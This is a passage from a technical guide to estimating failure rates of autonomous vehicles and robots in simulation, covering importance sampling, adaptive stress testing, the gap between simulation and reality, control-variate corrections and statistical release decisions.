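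If mattresses appear in 3 of 10,000 scenarios, the true failure rate is three in a million. With a weight of 0.0002, the team still estimates one in a million, whether it runs 20,000 rollouts or 20 billion, because extra rollouts reduce only the sampling error. If the team estimated the mattress frequency from 20 events in its driving logs, that estimate has a standard error of about 22%. The combined error is about 24% with 20,000 rollouts and stays above about 22% however many the team runs, so it would do better to search more logs.

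The assumption that nothing else causes a failure is just as important. If ordinary scenarios also fail once in a million times, the true rate doubles. But the 10,000 rollouts without a mattress would contain such a failure in only about 1 test in 100. In the other 99, the team would report half the true rate with an apparent error of 10%. In the one test that did contain an ordinary failure, that failure would have a weight of 2, and the estimate would jump to about 100 in a million. The method gives the right rate on average over many tests, but a team usually runs only one.

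### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches rare failures in stages and leaves the natural frequencies alone. The team picks a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap to another road user so far. It runs 1,000 ordinary rollouts and finds the gap that only the most dangerous 10% of them went below. It then goes back to the moment when each of those 100 crossed that threshold, makes ten copies, and continues each copy with new random numbers. The most dangerous 10% of the continuations start the next stage. If $L_k$ means reaching threshold $k$ and the last threshold is a collision, then

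$$p=P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

Six stages with a probability of 10% each give an overall failure probability of one in a million. If the runs within each stage are independent, 1,000 runs per stage give a standard error of 23% of the estimate. Reducing that to 10% takes 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in total, many of them only partial rollouts. Copies of the same run are similar, so the real error is usually larger.

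The simulator has to be able to save and restore a run partway through, and it has to include some randomness, or all ten copies will do the same thing. The measure of danger also has to rise before the failure happens. If danger is measured by distance to other road users, a car about to run a red light at a junction that looks empty will be rated safe, and an early stage may discard the run just before a cyclist appears.

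A related method adapts a mixture of sampling distributions, which helps when a system can fail in several unrelated ways. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, but its examples don't include failures as rare as one in a million.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

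Importance sampling gets harder on long drives because each decision whose probability was changed multiplies the rollout's weight by another factor. If another driver has a 10% chance of changing lane at each of 100 moments, and the team raises it to 20%, the average squared weight is 1.06 after one moment and about 430 after 100. The test is then roughly as informative as one with 1/430 as many rollouts.

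*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by changing very few decisions. The surrounding vehicles follow behaviour learned from recorded traffic. At a critical moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in. At all other moments, the behaviour is natural, so the weight doesn't change.

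Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic helps it learn about crashes. "Dense" refers to the remedy of deleting the uncritical moments from the training data and joining up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The reward penalises crashes with large weights because large weights make the estimate noisy. Rewarding crashes alone would have produced more of them without improving the estimate. A version that trained on data from its own evolving policy caused more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate.

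To measure the speed-up, Feng and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed before the confidence interval was within 30% of the estimate on either side:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
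| Real car on a motorway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The first row is the best supported, because the researchers ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and got a matching crash rate. But those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could not have detected a bias of 20%. Nobody drove a real car through 25 million track tests, so the last two speed-ups are relative to a calculated baseline. A count of tests also leaves out the computation needed to train the traffic, although a team can reuse the trained traffic to test several cars. Without further training, the same traffic was about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic for testing a second driving model.

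On the two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 0.321% of tests with trained traffic and 0.0000158% with natural traffic. The first rate is about 20,000 times the second, so estimating the natural crash rate from tests with trained traffic requires the weights.

### Adaptive stress testing

Sometimes a team wants an example of a failure more than it wants a rate. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

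$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E,$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $E$ is the set of failures, and the actions $a_t$ are disturbances such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. (They are not the car's own actions.) The search usually relies on reinforcement learning. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so that the total reflects the probability of the whole sequence. A run that ends without a failure gets a penalty, which is larger if the car never came close to one.

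For example, suppose sensor errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Over ten frames, a single error of three standard deviations lowers the log-probability by 4.5, while an error of one standard deviation in every frame lowers it by 5. If both cause a crash, the search ranks the single large error higher.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The paper explains that likelihood matters because a search for any crash will find plenty that no software could avoid, such as when an oncoming car swerves into your lane at the last moment. A differential version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for likely cases where only one fails, which helps a team find what a software update has broken.

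Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

### A count of failures is not a risk

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026) shows that the number of failures discovered is a poor measure of risk. Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated cut-in, adding errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. They generated these errors randomly, with adaptive stress testing, and with a diffusion model that they trained repeatedly on the error patterns that brought the vehicles closest together.

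| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |

All three rows used the same truck, scenario and assumed sensor. By the formula used for driverless miles, 2,000 random runs without a collision put the failure rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The 94.6% measures how well the search learned to cause collisions, not the truck's failure rate. It also doesn't measure how many different faults the truck has, because the search had settled on similar patterns, which Warner and colleagues sorted into three groups.

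The average log-probability was −2,870 for the runs from adaptive stress testing and −1,491 for those from the diffusion model. If the runs were of similar length, those from adaptive stress testing were typically less likely by a factor of about $10^{600}$. Their collisions may still point to a weakness worth fixing, but those exact errors are very unlikely to occur on a road.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also distinguishes estimating the probability of failures from searching for individual failures, which usually covers only some of the possible ones. It proposes an importance-sampling estimate with an error guarantee for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee covers sampling error but can't correct a wrong frequency.

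Once the search has found a type of failure, a team can improve the estimate by running that type more often and weighting it by how often it occurs in real driving. The team should also draw a share of the rollouts, say 10%, from natural traffic. Then $q(x)$ is at least $0.1P(x)$ and no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the largest jumps in the estimate. The estimate will still miss a one-in-a-million failure that the search didn't find and the team didn't think of.

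### Failures at the edge of the simulator

A failure can have a low probability under the model and still be plausible in reality. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one moment to the next, so an error of one standard deviation in the same direction for 50 frames is about $10^{11}$ times less likely than no error at all, even though a badly mounted camera would produce it every day. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets their assumed accuracy limits should be at least as safe as the one in the simulation. That seems too strong, because a sensor can stay within those limits in every frame and still be wrong in the same direction throughout.

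Warner and colleagues classed four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable because stopping in time would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². But a planner can cause such a collision by following too closely ten seconds earlier, so someone has to review the whole run before dismissing the failure.

The larger difficulty is that all these methods spend most of their rollouts in extreme situations, where simulators have been checked least, such as when tyres slide, drivers brake in panic, or cameras end up far from the recorded route. If the simulated car hits the mattress 1% of the time but a real car on a wet road would hit it 4% of the time, the estimate is too low by a factor of four. Importance sampling reduces the number of rollouts needed but does not correct this error. A search can also learn to exploit faults in the simulator, as the navigation robots did when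 they slid along walls.

Even natural traffic in a simulator may be wrong in this way. In Feng and colleagues' motorway tests, other vehicles complete every lane change in one second. Real drivers usually take several seconds, which gives the car behind more time to react, so the simulation probably contains too many abrupt cut-ins. The trained traffic can therefore match the simulated motorway's crash rate and still overstate the rate on a real one.

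## Check the simulator against reality and correct its estimates

To find errors in a simulator, such as tyres that grip too well or drivers who react too slowly, a team has to run the same system in simulation and in reality and compare the results. Running more simulated rollouts can't reveal these errors.

The reality gap can make a test's verdict wrong in two ways. If the simulator is easier than the real world, the system can pass in simulation and then fail on the road, so the test gives *false confidence*, which can get someone hurt. If the simulator is harder than the real world, or faulty, it produces *false alarms*, which are failures that wouldn't happen in reality. These mostly waste engineers' time, though they can also lead engineers to make a good car overcautious.

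### Six places where the gap can arise

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Component | What it covers | Example of a mismatch | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road and weather | The real bend has gravel on it | False confidence |
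| Actors | Other road users | The simulated driver behind never brakes | False alarm |
| Perception | Sensors and what they deliver | Simulated images have no glare | False confidence |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position | The simulator supplies the exact position | False confidence |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and vehicle motion | Simulated brakes respond instantly | False confidence |
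| Computing | The driving software and its hardware | The simulated world pauses while a slow network finishes | False confidence |

Recording these components separately helps because many tests mix them. In the track tests by Feng and colleagues, a real car drove among virtual traffic. Those tests could have exposed a bad tyre model, but not the virtual vehicles' unrealistically quick lane changes.

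Errors in two components can also cancel out. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² and the real one at 6, and the simulated detector is 0.2 seconds slower than the real one. At 15 m/s, the stronger brakes shorten the simulated stopping distance by 2.7 metres and the slower detector lengthens it by 3, so the total is nearly right. At 25 m/s, the same two errors make the simulated car stop in 2.4 metres less than the real one. A team that compared stopping distances only at 15 m/s would miss both errors.

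### What 235 studies compared

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 try to reduce it. Perception was the most common concern. None was mainly about localisation, although seven had it among their research targets.

Nearly all the studies (222) report some kind of evaluation, but the reference they compared against varies widely. In 55 studies, the reference had a real scene, real sensing and real control. Fifty of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, and the other five used recordings. Another 49 had real scenes and sensor data but no reference for the car's control. In 14, the reference was entirely simulated, and 40 had no reference for the scene, sensing or control. So only about one study in five compared its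 results with a complete physical system, and some of those used small-scale model vehicles.

The studies also measured different things:

| Type of measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used at least two of these types, nine used at least three, and three used all four.

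A difference between the simulator and reality changes a test's verdict only if it alters the car's driving enough to move it across the pass mark. A simulated hedge in the wrong shade of green may have no effect on the driving. A brake delay of 50 milliseconds, which comparing images would not detect, moves the stopping point by 75 centimetres at 15 m/s, turning a pass into a collision if the car had 50 centimetres to spare.

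*Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) describes an earlier experiment showing that image scores can mislead. Stocco and Lambertenghi used two kinds of neural network to make simulated images look more like photographs, then tested the results on vehicle detection and lane keeping, using paired real and simulated images. Established measures of image quality did not consistently match how the driving systems behaved, but measures tuned to each task did better.

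The survey can't establish how many studies traced a difference between simulation and reality from the sensors through to the test verdict. It also covers only peer-reviewed work in English from one database, so it leaves out any comparisons that companies have made but not published.

### A validation procedure

The team should start with the claim it wants the simulator to support, since a simulator can be good enough for one claim and useless for another. The reconstructed Munich street, for example, could show whether the network reached the end but not how much room it left.

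The team then chooses *paired runs*, each consisting of a real run and a simulated run of the same scenario, with the same software, starting state and pass criteria. Real runs of scenarios that the system passed in simulation can reveal only false confidence, and real runs of those it failed can reveal only false alarms, so the set should include both. It should also include cases close to the pass mark, where small errors change the verdict. For dangerous cases, the team can use dummies or a test track.

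Pairing each real image with an exact simulated copy is not always practical. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues rebuilt a Dutch road junction in a game engine. For each of four combinations of light and weather, they labelled 60 real images and generated 1,000 simulated ones with vehicles in random places. Image sets like these are quick to produce and can be used to compare average detection scores in rain or at night. But they can't show whether the detector fails on the same vehicles, because no simulated image corresponds to a particular real one.

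With exact pairs, the team compares the sensor outputs, then the behaviour, then the verdicts. Suppose it runs the cup-and-rack robot in 100 scenarios, once in each world:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 55 | 20 |
| Simulated failure | 5 | 20 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 75 of the 100 scenarios. Of the 75 simulated successes, 20 failed in reality, a false-confidence rate of 27% (95% interval about 18% to 38%). Of the 25 simulated failures, five succeeded in reality, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full table because a single agreement rate doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

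Comparing sensor data and behaviour helps explain why the simulator and reality disagree. If the camera images match and the hand reaches the same place, but the real cup slips, the fault is probably in the contact model. If the hand goes to a different place, the fault arises before the hand touches the cup.

It takes many pairs to show that the false-confidence rate is low, even if every simulated pass also passes in reality. With 20 such pairs, the rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 59 to get that limit down to 5%.

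The next step is a sensitivity analysis of the simulator's uncertain settings. In the earlier friction example, the result for a fast lift changed between coefficients of 0.40 and 0.45. A team that knows the real coefficient only to within 0.05 should treat that result as unresolved until it has better evidence from the real arm.

Finally, the team writes down the range of conditions in which it may use the simulator, such as rigid cups of 200 to 400 grams, hand speeds up to 20 cm/s and uniform lighting. A simulated success with a wet glass is outside that range, however realistic it looks. The range applies only to one version of the simulator and one version of the system. After updating either, the team should repeat at least the pairs that the change could affect.

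### A stunt turn on a real car

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) show how comparing a simulator with reality can reveal the limits of its usefulness. They tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180° and drives on forwards in the same direction. They ran 1,152 trials in the CARLA simulator and used the results to choose a safe setting for two J-turns with a real Mini in a car park.

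| | First real turn | Second real turn | Average accepted simulated turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179° | 171° | 182° |
| Peak rate of rotation | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak body roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The simulator correctly predicted that the car would turn round, but the sideways acceleration it reports is about twice the 8.8 m/s² that a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can supply. A car leans more as sideways acceleration rises, yet the simulated car rolled far less than the real one despite much higher acceleration. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. They conclude that the simulator's headings are usable but its forces and roll are not, so it would be a poor test of whether the car might tip over.

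They also report that the real car's rate of rotation matches the simulation's once they allow for the real car's lower speed. Two turns are too few to support that. If the car peaked at the reported 5.6 m/s in both turns, it rotated at about 7° per metre in one and 23° per metre in the other, compared with about 16° per metre in simulation.

The real turns took place only where the simulator had predicted success. This was responsible, but it meant that the experiment couldn't reveal false alarms, where the simulator predicted a failure that wouldn't have happened in reality. There may have been many. The controller had succeeded in about 90% of trials under the conditions it was developed in, but it succeeded in only 16.9% of the 1,152 simulated trials. In a quarter of those, the turn began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, and every one failed, probably because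 the car was still settling on its suspension. Chandra Shekar and colleagues count this as a condition that was new to the controller. But a real car doesn't drop onto the road just before a manoeuvre, so these failures may be due more to the simulator than to the controller. Without them, the success rate is 22.6%.

The scoring rule caused false alarms too. In this project's CARLA trials, the built-in score rejected 73 good turns only because the software had registered a collision while resetting the scene. It also gave its highest rating, 54%, to a setting at which the car never completed the turn under control and only coasted round afterwards. Checking the simulator therefore includes checking its scoring code.

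### The right order with the wrong rates

A simulator that ranks systems correctly can still give the wrong pass/fail result for every one. If two versions of a driving system fail in 4% and 2% of simulated runs but 12% and 6% of real ones, both meet a 5% limit in simulation but exceed it in reality.

A simulator can support a ranking of two versions if its errors are similar for both, but it can support an estimate of either version's rate only if the errors are small or the team knows their size. Comparing simulated and real results across several versions can test the ranking, but checking one version's rate requires paired simulated and real runs of that version.

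Rankings can also hold for some comparisons and not others. Fokkinga and colleagues discuss SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset whose creators compared it with BDD100K, a large set of real recordings. Detection scores fell in similar ways on both as conditions moved away from those in training. But scores were slightly higher on the simulated images, and they were best in clear weather in SHIFT and under overcast skies in the real recordings. A team could reasonably use SHIFT to find out whether a detector is sensitive to changes in conditions, but not to find out which weather it performs best in.

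### Repeated runs and rival simulators

Two runs of the same scenario can differ even when the simulator is perfect. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$ in both worlds, a simulated run and a real run give different verdicts with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

For $p=0.9$, two real runs would disagree 18% of the time. A team that found the same rate of disagreement between simulated and real runs might blame the simulator. It would have to repeat some of the real runs to learn how often they disagree with each other.

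Real results can vary widely, as they did in the 2020 track tests with a pedestrian. Peak sideways acceleration differed by a factor of three between the two real J-turns. Simulated results also vary, as with the 5-point differences on Bench2Drive. Some simulators give different results even with identical settings, for example because a busy computer delivers an image slightly late. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this randomness makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure but isn't part of it.

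Different simulators can disagree far more. Stocco presents an experiment that compared two general-purpose simulators, alone and combined, with a *digital twin*, a detailed virtual copy of a particular vehicle (here, a small-scale car). The correlations with the twin depended heavily on which network was steering:

| Steering network | Lowest correlation with the twin | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
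| Chauffeur | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Epoch | 0.39 | 0.59 |

A simulator that seems reliable for testing Chauffeur could therefore be unreliable for testing Epoch. In another experiment, four ways of searching for failures used the simulators BeamNG and Donkey, separately or together. The share of failures that counted as valid ranged from 46% to 99%, and Stocco concludes that a reported failure is more believable when simulators agree on it.

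That is useful for deciding which failures to investigate first. But the digital twin is also a simulation, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with a physical car. For example, if both simulators leave out gravel, the results from both will show the bend as safe.

Knowing where simulators disagree can also save computing time. Stocco describes a method that runs some scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, then trains a model to predict when their verdicts will agree. The detailed simulator then runs only the scenarios where the prediction is uncertain. The method could also help a team choose which scenarios to repeat on a real car.

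### Use paired runs to correct an estimate

Paired runs can help a team estimate the real rate, as well as decide whether to approve or reject a simulator. If the team knows how the real and simulated results differ in the pairs, it can use many extra simulated runs to improve its estimate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, does this with *control variates*, a standard statistical method.

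Let $F_i$ be the real outcome in scenario $i$ and $G_i$ the simulated one, for $n$ paired scenarios. The team also has $k$ scenarios with only a simulated outcome $G'_j$. The estimate of the average real outcome is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i+\beta\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\right).$$

The bracket measures whether the paired scenarios were unusually easy or hard for the simulated system. If they were easy, the real results are probably too good, and the correction lowers them. The bracket is zero on average as long as both sets of scenarios come from the same distribution, so a fixed $\beta$ leaves the estimate right on average, even if the simulator is far too optimistic.

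The choice of $\beta$ affects only the random error. The pairs and the extra runs are independent, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac1n\Big[\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\Big]+\frac{\beta^2}{k}\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best value, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

$$\beta^*=\frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\rho^2\right),$$

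where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the real and simulated outcomes. The variance from real runs alone is $\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$, so the pairs and extra simulations are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\frac{k}{n+k}\rho^2}$$

real runs. With 100 pairs and 900 extra simulated runs, the results are:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of real runs |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 179 |
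| 0.9 | 369 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 |

A moderate correlation helps little, even with more simulation. At a correlation of 0.5, unlimited simulated runs would raise the figure only from 129 to 133.

In the robot example, the real success rate in the 100 pairs was 60% and the simulated rate was 75%. Suppose 900 more simulated runs have a success rate of 72%. The table of verdicts gives a correlation of 0.47 and a $\beta^*$ of 0.48, so the corrected estimate is

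$$0.60+0.48\times(0.72-0.75)\approx0.586.$$

The standard error falls from 4.9 to 4.4 percentage points, about what the team would get from 125 real runs. The gain is modest, but the estimate is far better than the 72% from simulation alone.

The correlation in this formula is between outcomes in individual scenarios for one version of the system. The correlations of 0.88 and 0.99 reported for robot world models compare the average scores of different policies, so they can't be used in the formula.

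Random variation between runs also limits the correlation between real and simulated results. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time in half of the scenarios and 45% of the time in the others. Even with a perfect simulator, the correlation between single real and simulated runs would be only 0.30. If the team averaged many simulated runs of each scenario, the correlation would rise to 0.55, and 100 pairs of real and simulated results would be as informative as about 137 real runs instead of 109. Luo and colleagues leave the best use of repeated simulated runs to future work.

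### How 138 drives did the work of 807

*Sim2Val* combined real and simulated driving to estimate the average distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections. Luo and colleagues had logs of 138 real drives, rebuilt each scene in a neural simulator and ran the same driving policy in it. Adding 781 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. On curved roads, 75 real drives combined with simulation gave the same precision as about 246 real drives alone.

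The intersection figure is close to the maximum. No correction can make the runs worth more than their total number, here 919. (The formula with the paper's correlation of 0.995 gives about 870 drives, while 807 follows from its measured variances.)

Such a high correlation is probably hard to match elsewhere. Each simulation rebuilt the drive it was compared with and used the same policy, so the simulated car was likely to pass other vehicles at nearly the same distance. If a new policy took a different path through the intersection, the accuracy of the simulation would depend much more on how well the simulator predicts new views and other drivers' reactions. The measure was also an average distance, not a collision rate.

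When the correlation is weak, a team can train a small network to predict the real outcome from the simulated one and facts about the scenario. Luo and colleagues tried this in nuPlan, using open-loop scores to estimate closed-loop ones, which take more compute to produce. In scenes near long vehicles, 350 pairs of open-loop and closed-loop scores gave as good an estimate as 715 closed-loop runs, and the network reduced the number of pairs needed to 303.

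Their test with a four-legged robot was less successful. They measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 real trials, each paired with a simulated one, and in 400 extra simulated trials. The correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, so the simulator was almost useless for this purpose. Training a network on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, and the paper says that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure appears to leave out the 50 trials used for training. Based on the paper's variances, the saving was about 6%.

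### When the scenarios can't be paired

*Prediction-powered inference* averages a model's predictions over many cases without real results, then adds the average of the real result minus the prediction over the cases that have real results. If the prediction is the simulator's result, this is the control-variate estimate with $\beta=1$.

SureSim, a 2025 method for robot trials, works on this principle. It recreates real trials in simulation, reruns the policy there, and uses the paired results to correct the estimate from a larger set of simulated trials. With $\beta=1$, the estimate in the cup example would be 57%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. That is slightly worse than the 4.9 points from the real trials alone, because the simulator's results are too noisy to justify full weight. Newer versions of prediction-powered inference choose the weight from the data, as control variates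 do.

Some trials can't be recreated because nobody knows exactly where the objects were. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *X4Val* with a robot that stacks one block on another. They had 100 real trials and 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy, with no matching block positions. They also arranged the real blocks in 200 more ways and photographed them without running the robot, which takes much less time than a trial.

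They then trained a network to predict success from a picture of the starting position, first on the simulated trials and then on the real ones. If $f(z)$ is the prediction for picture $z$, the estimate from $m$ extra pictures and $n$ real trials is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}f(z'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F_i-f(z_i)\big].$$

The second average corrects the network's errors, but the correction would be too small if the network had been trained on the same trials. The researchers therefore split the real trials into groups. With ten groups, they train the network on 90 trials, measure its errors on the other ten, and repeat until they have measured the errors on every group. This gave a more precise estimate of the success rate than the real trials alone, and using more groups tended to help.

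The method was also tested on two driving problems. In the first, a policy trained in the United States was tested on German recordings. Using older American results reduced the variance by 15 to 20%, equivalent to adding roughly 18 to 25% more German test clips. This experiment measured displacement error, which is a poor guide to how a car drives. In the second, results from five earlier policies helped to evaluate a sixth. The variance fell by 38.4%, so 200 test runs gave about the same precision as 325 would have without the method. This experiment used simulated closed-loop scores in place of real ones. Neither experiment therefore shows how much real driving the method would save.

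### What the correction can't fix

The scenarios in the paired runs and the extra simulated runs have to come from the same distribution. In the cup example, suppose the 900 extra simulated runs include more cluttered tables than the 100 pairs and succeed 60% of the time instead of 72%. The corrected estimate drops from 58.6% to 52.8%, although the robot hasn't changed. Teams are likely to make this mistake because they tend to simulate difficult cases more often. They can avoid it by weighting the runs by exposure, as in importance sampling.

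The method also estimates averages, which Luo and colleagues say may miss what matters for safety. Suppose a car crashes once in 10,000 scenarios and the team has 1,000 pairs. There is a 90% chance that none of the real runs contains a crash. If none does, the estimated covariance and $\beta$ are both zero, and the team gets a crash rate of zero with no apparent error, however many crashes the extra simulated runs contain. Paired runs can still help with events that happen often enough to measure, such as hard braking, but the team needs separate evidence of how hard braking relates to crashes.

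The relationship between simulated and real results may change with a new version of the system. Suppose the old robot policy's simulated success rate was 15 percentage points above its real rate. The new policy has learned a grip that works only in the simulator, so its simulated rate is 30 points too high. If the team subtracts the old 15 points, it still overestimates the new policy's success rate by 15 points. Old results can safely help train the predictor, as in *X4Val*, but the real runs used to correct it have to come from the new version.

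## Use the results in a release decision

A team with a trustworthy estimate still has to decide whether to release the system, which usually means deciding whether to replace an older version already in use. Running both versions on the same scenarios is the most efficient way to compare them.

### Compare the old and new versions

Suppose a team runs both versions of its driving software through 10,000 scenarios:

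| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,770 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 150 |

The old version failed 200 times and the new one 180 times. If the team had tested each version on its own set of 10,000 scenarios, a difference of 20 could easily be luck (p is about 0.30). But here the two versions got the same result in 9,920 scenarios, which contain no information about which version is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 80. If the versions were equally good, each of those 80 scenarios would be as likely to favour one as the other. With $b$ scenarios that only the new version failed and $c$ that only the old version failed,

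$$\chi^2=\frac{(c-b)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(50-30)^2}{50+30}=5,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.025. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 40. The new version's failure rate is 0.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.38.

The test treats the 80 scenarios as independent. If 36 of the 50 improvements are variants of one closed-lane incident, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 36. Counting them as one improvement leaves 15 improvements against 30 new failures. The formula gives 5 again, now in favour of the old version.

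Chance also affects the results of individual scenarios. If the software fails each of 160 scenarios half the time, two identical copies would get different results in about 80 of them. Before engineers investigate one of the 30 new failures, they should run both versions another 20 times in that scenario.

### Weigh the failures

McNemar's test counts every scenario equally. To compare the harm that two versions would do, the team multiplies each change by the scenario's exposure $w(s)$ and by a severity $v(s)$, such as the chance that the collision seriously injures someone:

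$$\Delta=\sum_s w(s)\,v(s)\,\big[Y_{\text{new}}(s)-Y_{\text{old}}(s)\big].$$

As before, $Y$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 50 fixed failures were scrapes while parking, and the 30 new ones are collisions with pedestrians crossing at dusk:

| | Exposure per scenario, per million km | Collisions per million km | Serious injuries per collision | Serious injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
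| 50 fixed failures | 0.2 | 10 fewer | 0.001 | 0.01 fewer |
| 30 new failures | 0.01 | 0.3 more | 0.1 | 0.03 more |

Per million km, the new version has 9.7 fewer collisions but 0.02 additional serious injuries. It looks better than the old version in the plain count and better still when the results are weighted by exposure, but worse when they are also weighted by severity. The new version would look better again if dusk crossings were less than a third as common as the team assumed, so the team should check that exposure figure first.

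In a weighted total, a benefit to one group can also offset harm to another. Waymo prevents this by setting separate pass marks for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

### Thresholds and failures that block a release

A team should set its pass threshold before it runs the test, and compare it with the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the limit is one failure per 1,000 scenarios and the new version fails 8 of 10,000. The observed rate is under the limit, but the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is about 1.4 per 1,000, so the version does not pass. To pass, it could have failed at most four scenarios. A version with a true rate of 0.8 per 1,000 would pass only about one time in ten, so the team would need to run more scenarios to pass such a version reliably.

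If the threshold is set only relative to the previous release, performance can decline slowly. For example, if each release may have a failure rate 2% higher than the last, the rate could be 49% higher after 20 releases. Comparing every release with one fixed reference prevents this.

Some failures should block a release whatever the overall result, such as hitting a pedestrian whom the old version reliably avoided. But a rule that forbids any failure is unworkable on a large set of scenarios. A good version with a 0.1% chance of failing each of 1,000 must-pass scenarios would still fail at least one 63% of the time. The team can rerun each failed scenario 100 times and block the release if the failure recurs more than once. A single run will usually miss a fault that appears in 5% of runs, so the most serious scenarios need repeated runs from the start.

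Comparing many candidates with the old version also produces false winners. Even if none of 20 candidates is better, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better (assuming independent results). This is another reason to save the held-back scenarios for a single test of the chosen candidate.

Held-back scenarios don't help if the policy has learned the faults of the simulator it trained in, because every scenario run there has the same faults. Testing in a second simulator that wasn't used for training is a partial check. If the new version's success rate rises by 6 points in the training simulator but by only 1 point in the other, most of the improvement probably won't appear on the road.

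### A careful human driver as the pass mark

A team can require its software to do at least as well as a good human driver in the same scenario, instead of choosing a failure rate. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to avoid any crash that a "competent and careful" driver could have avoided. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the regulation's model of this driver, which covers cars cutting in, cars ahead leaving the lane and ordinary following.

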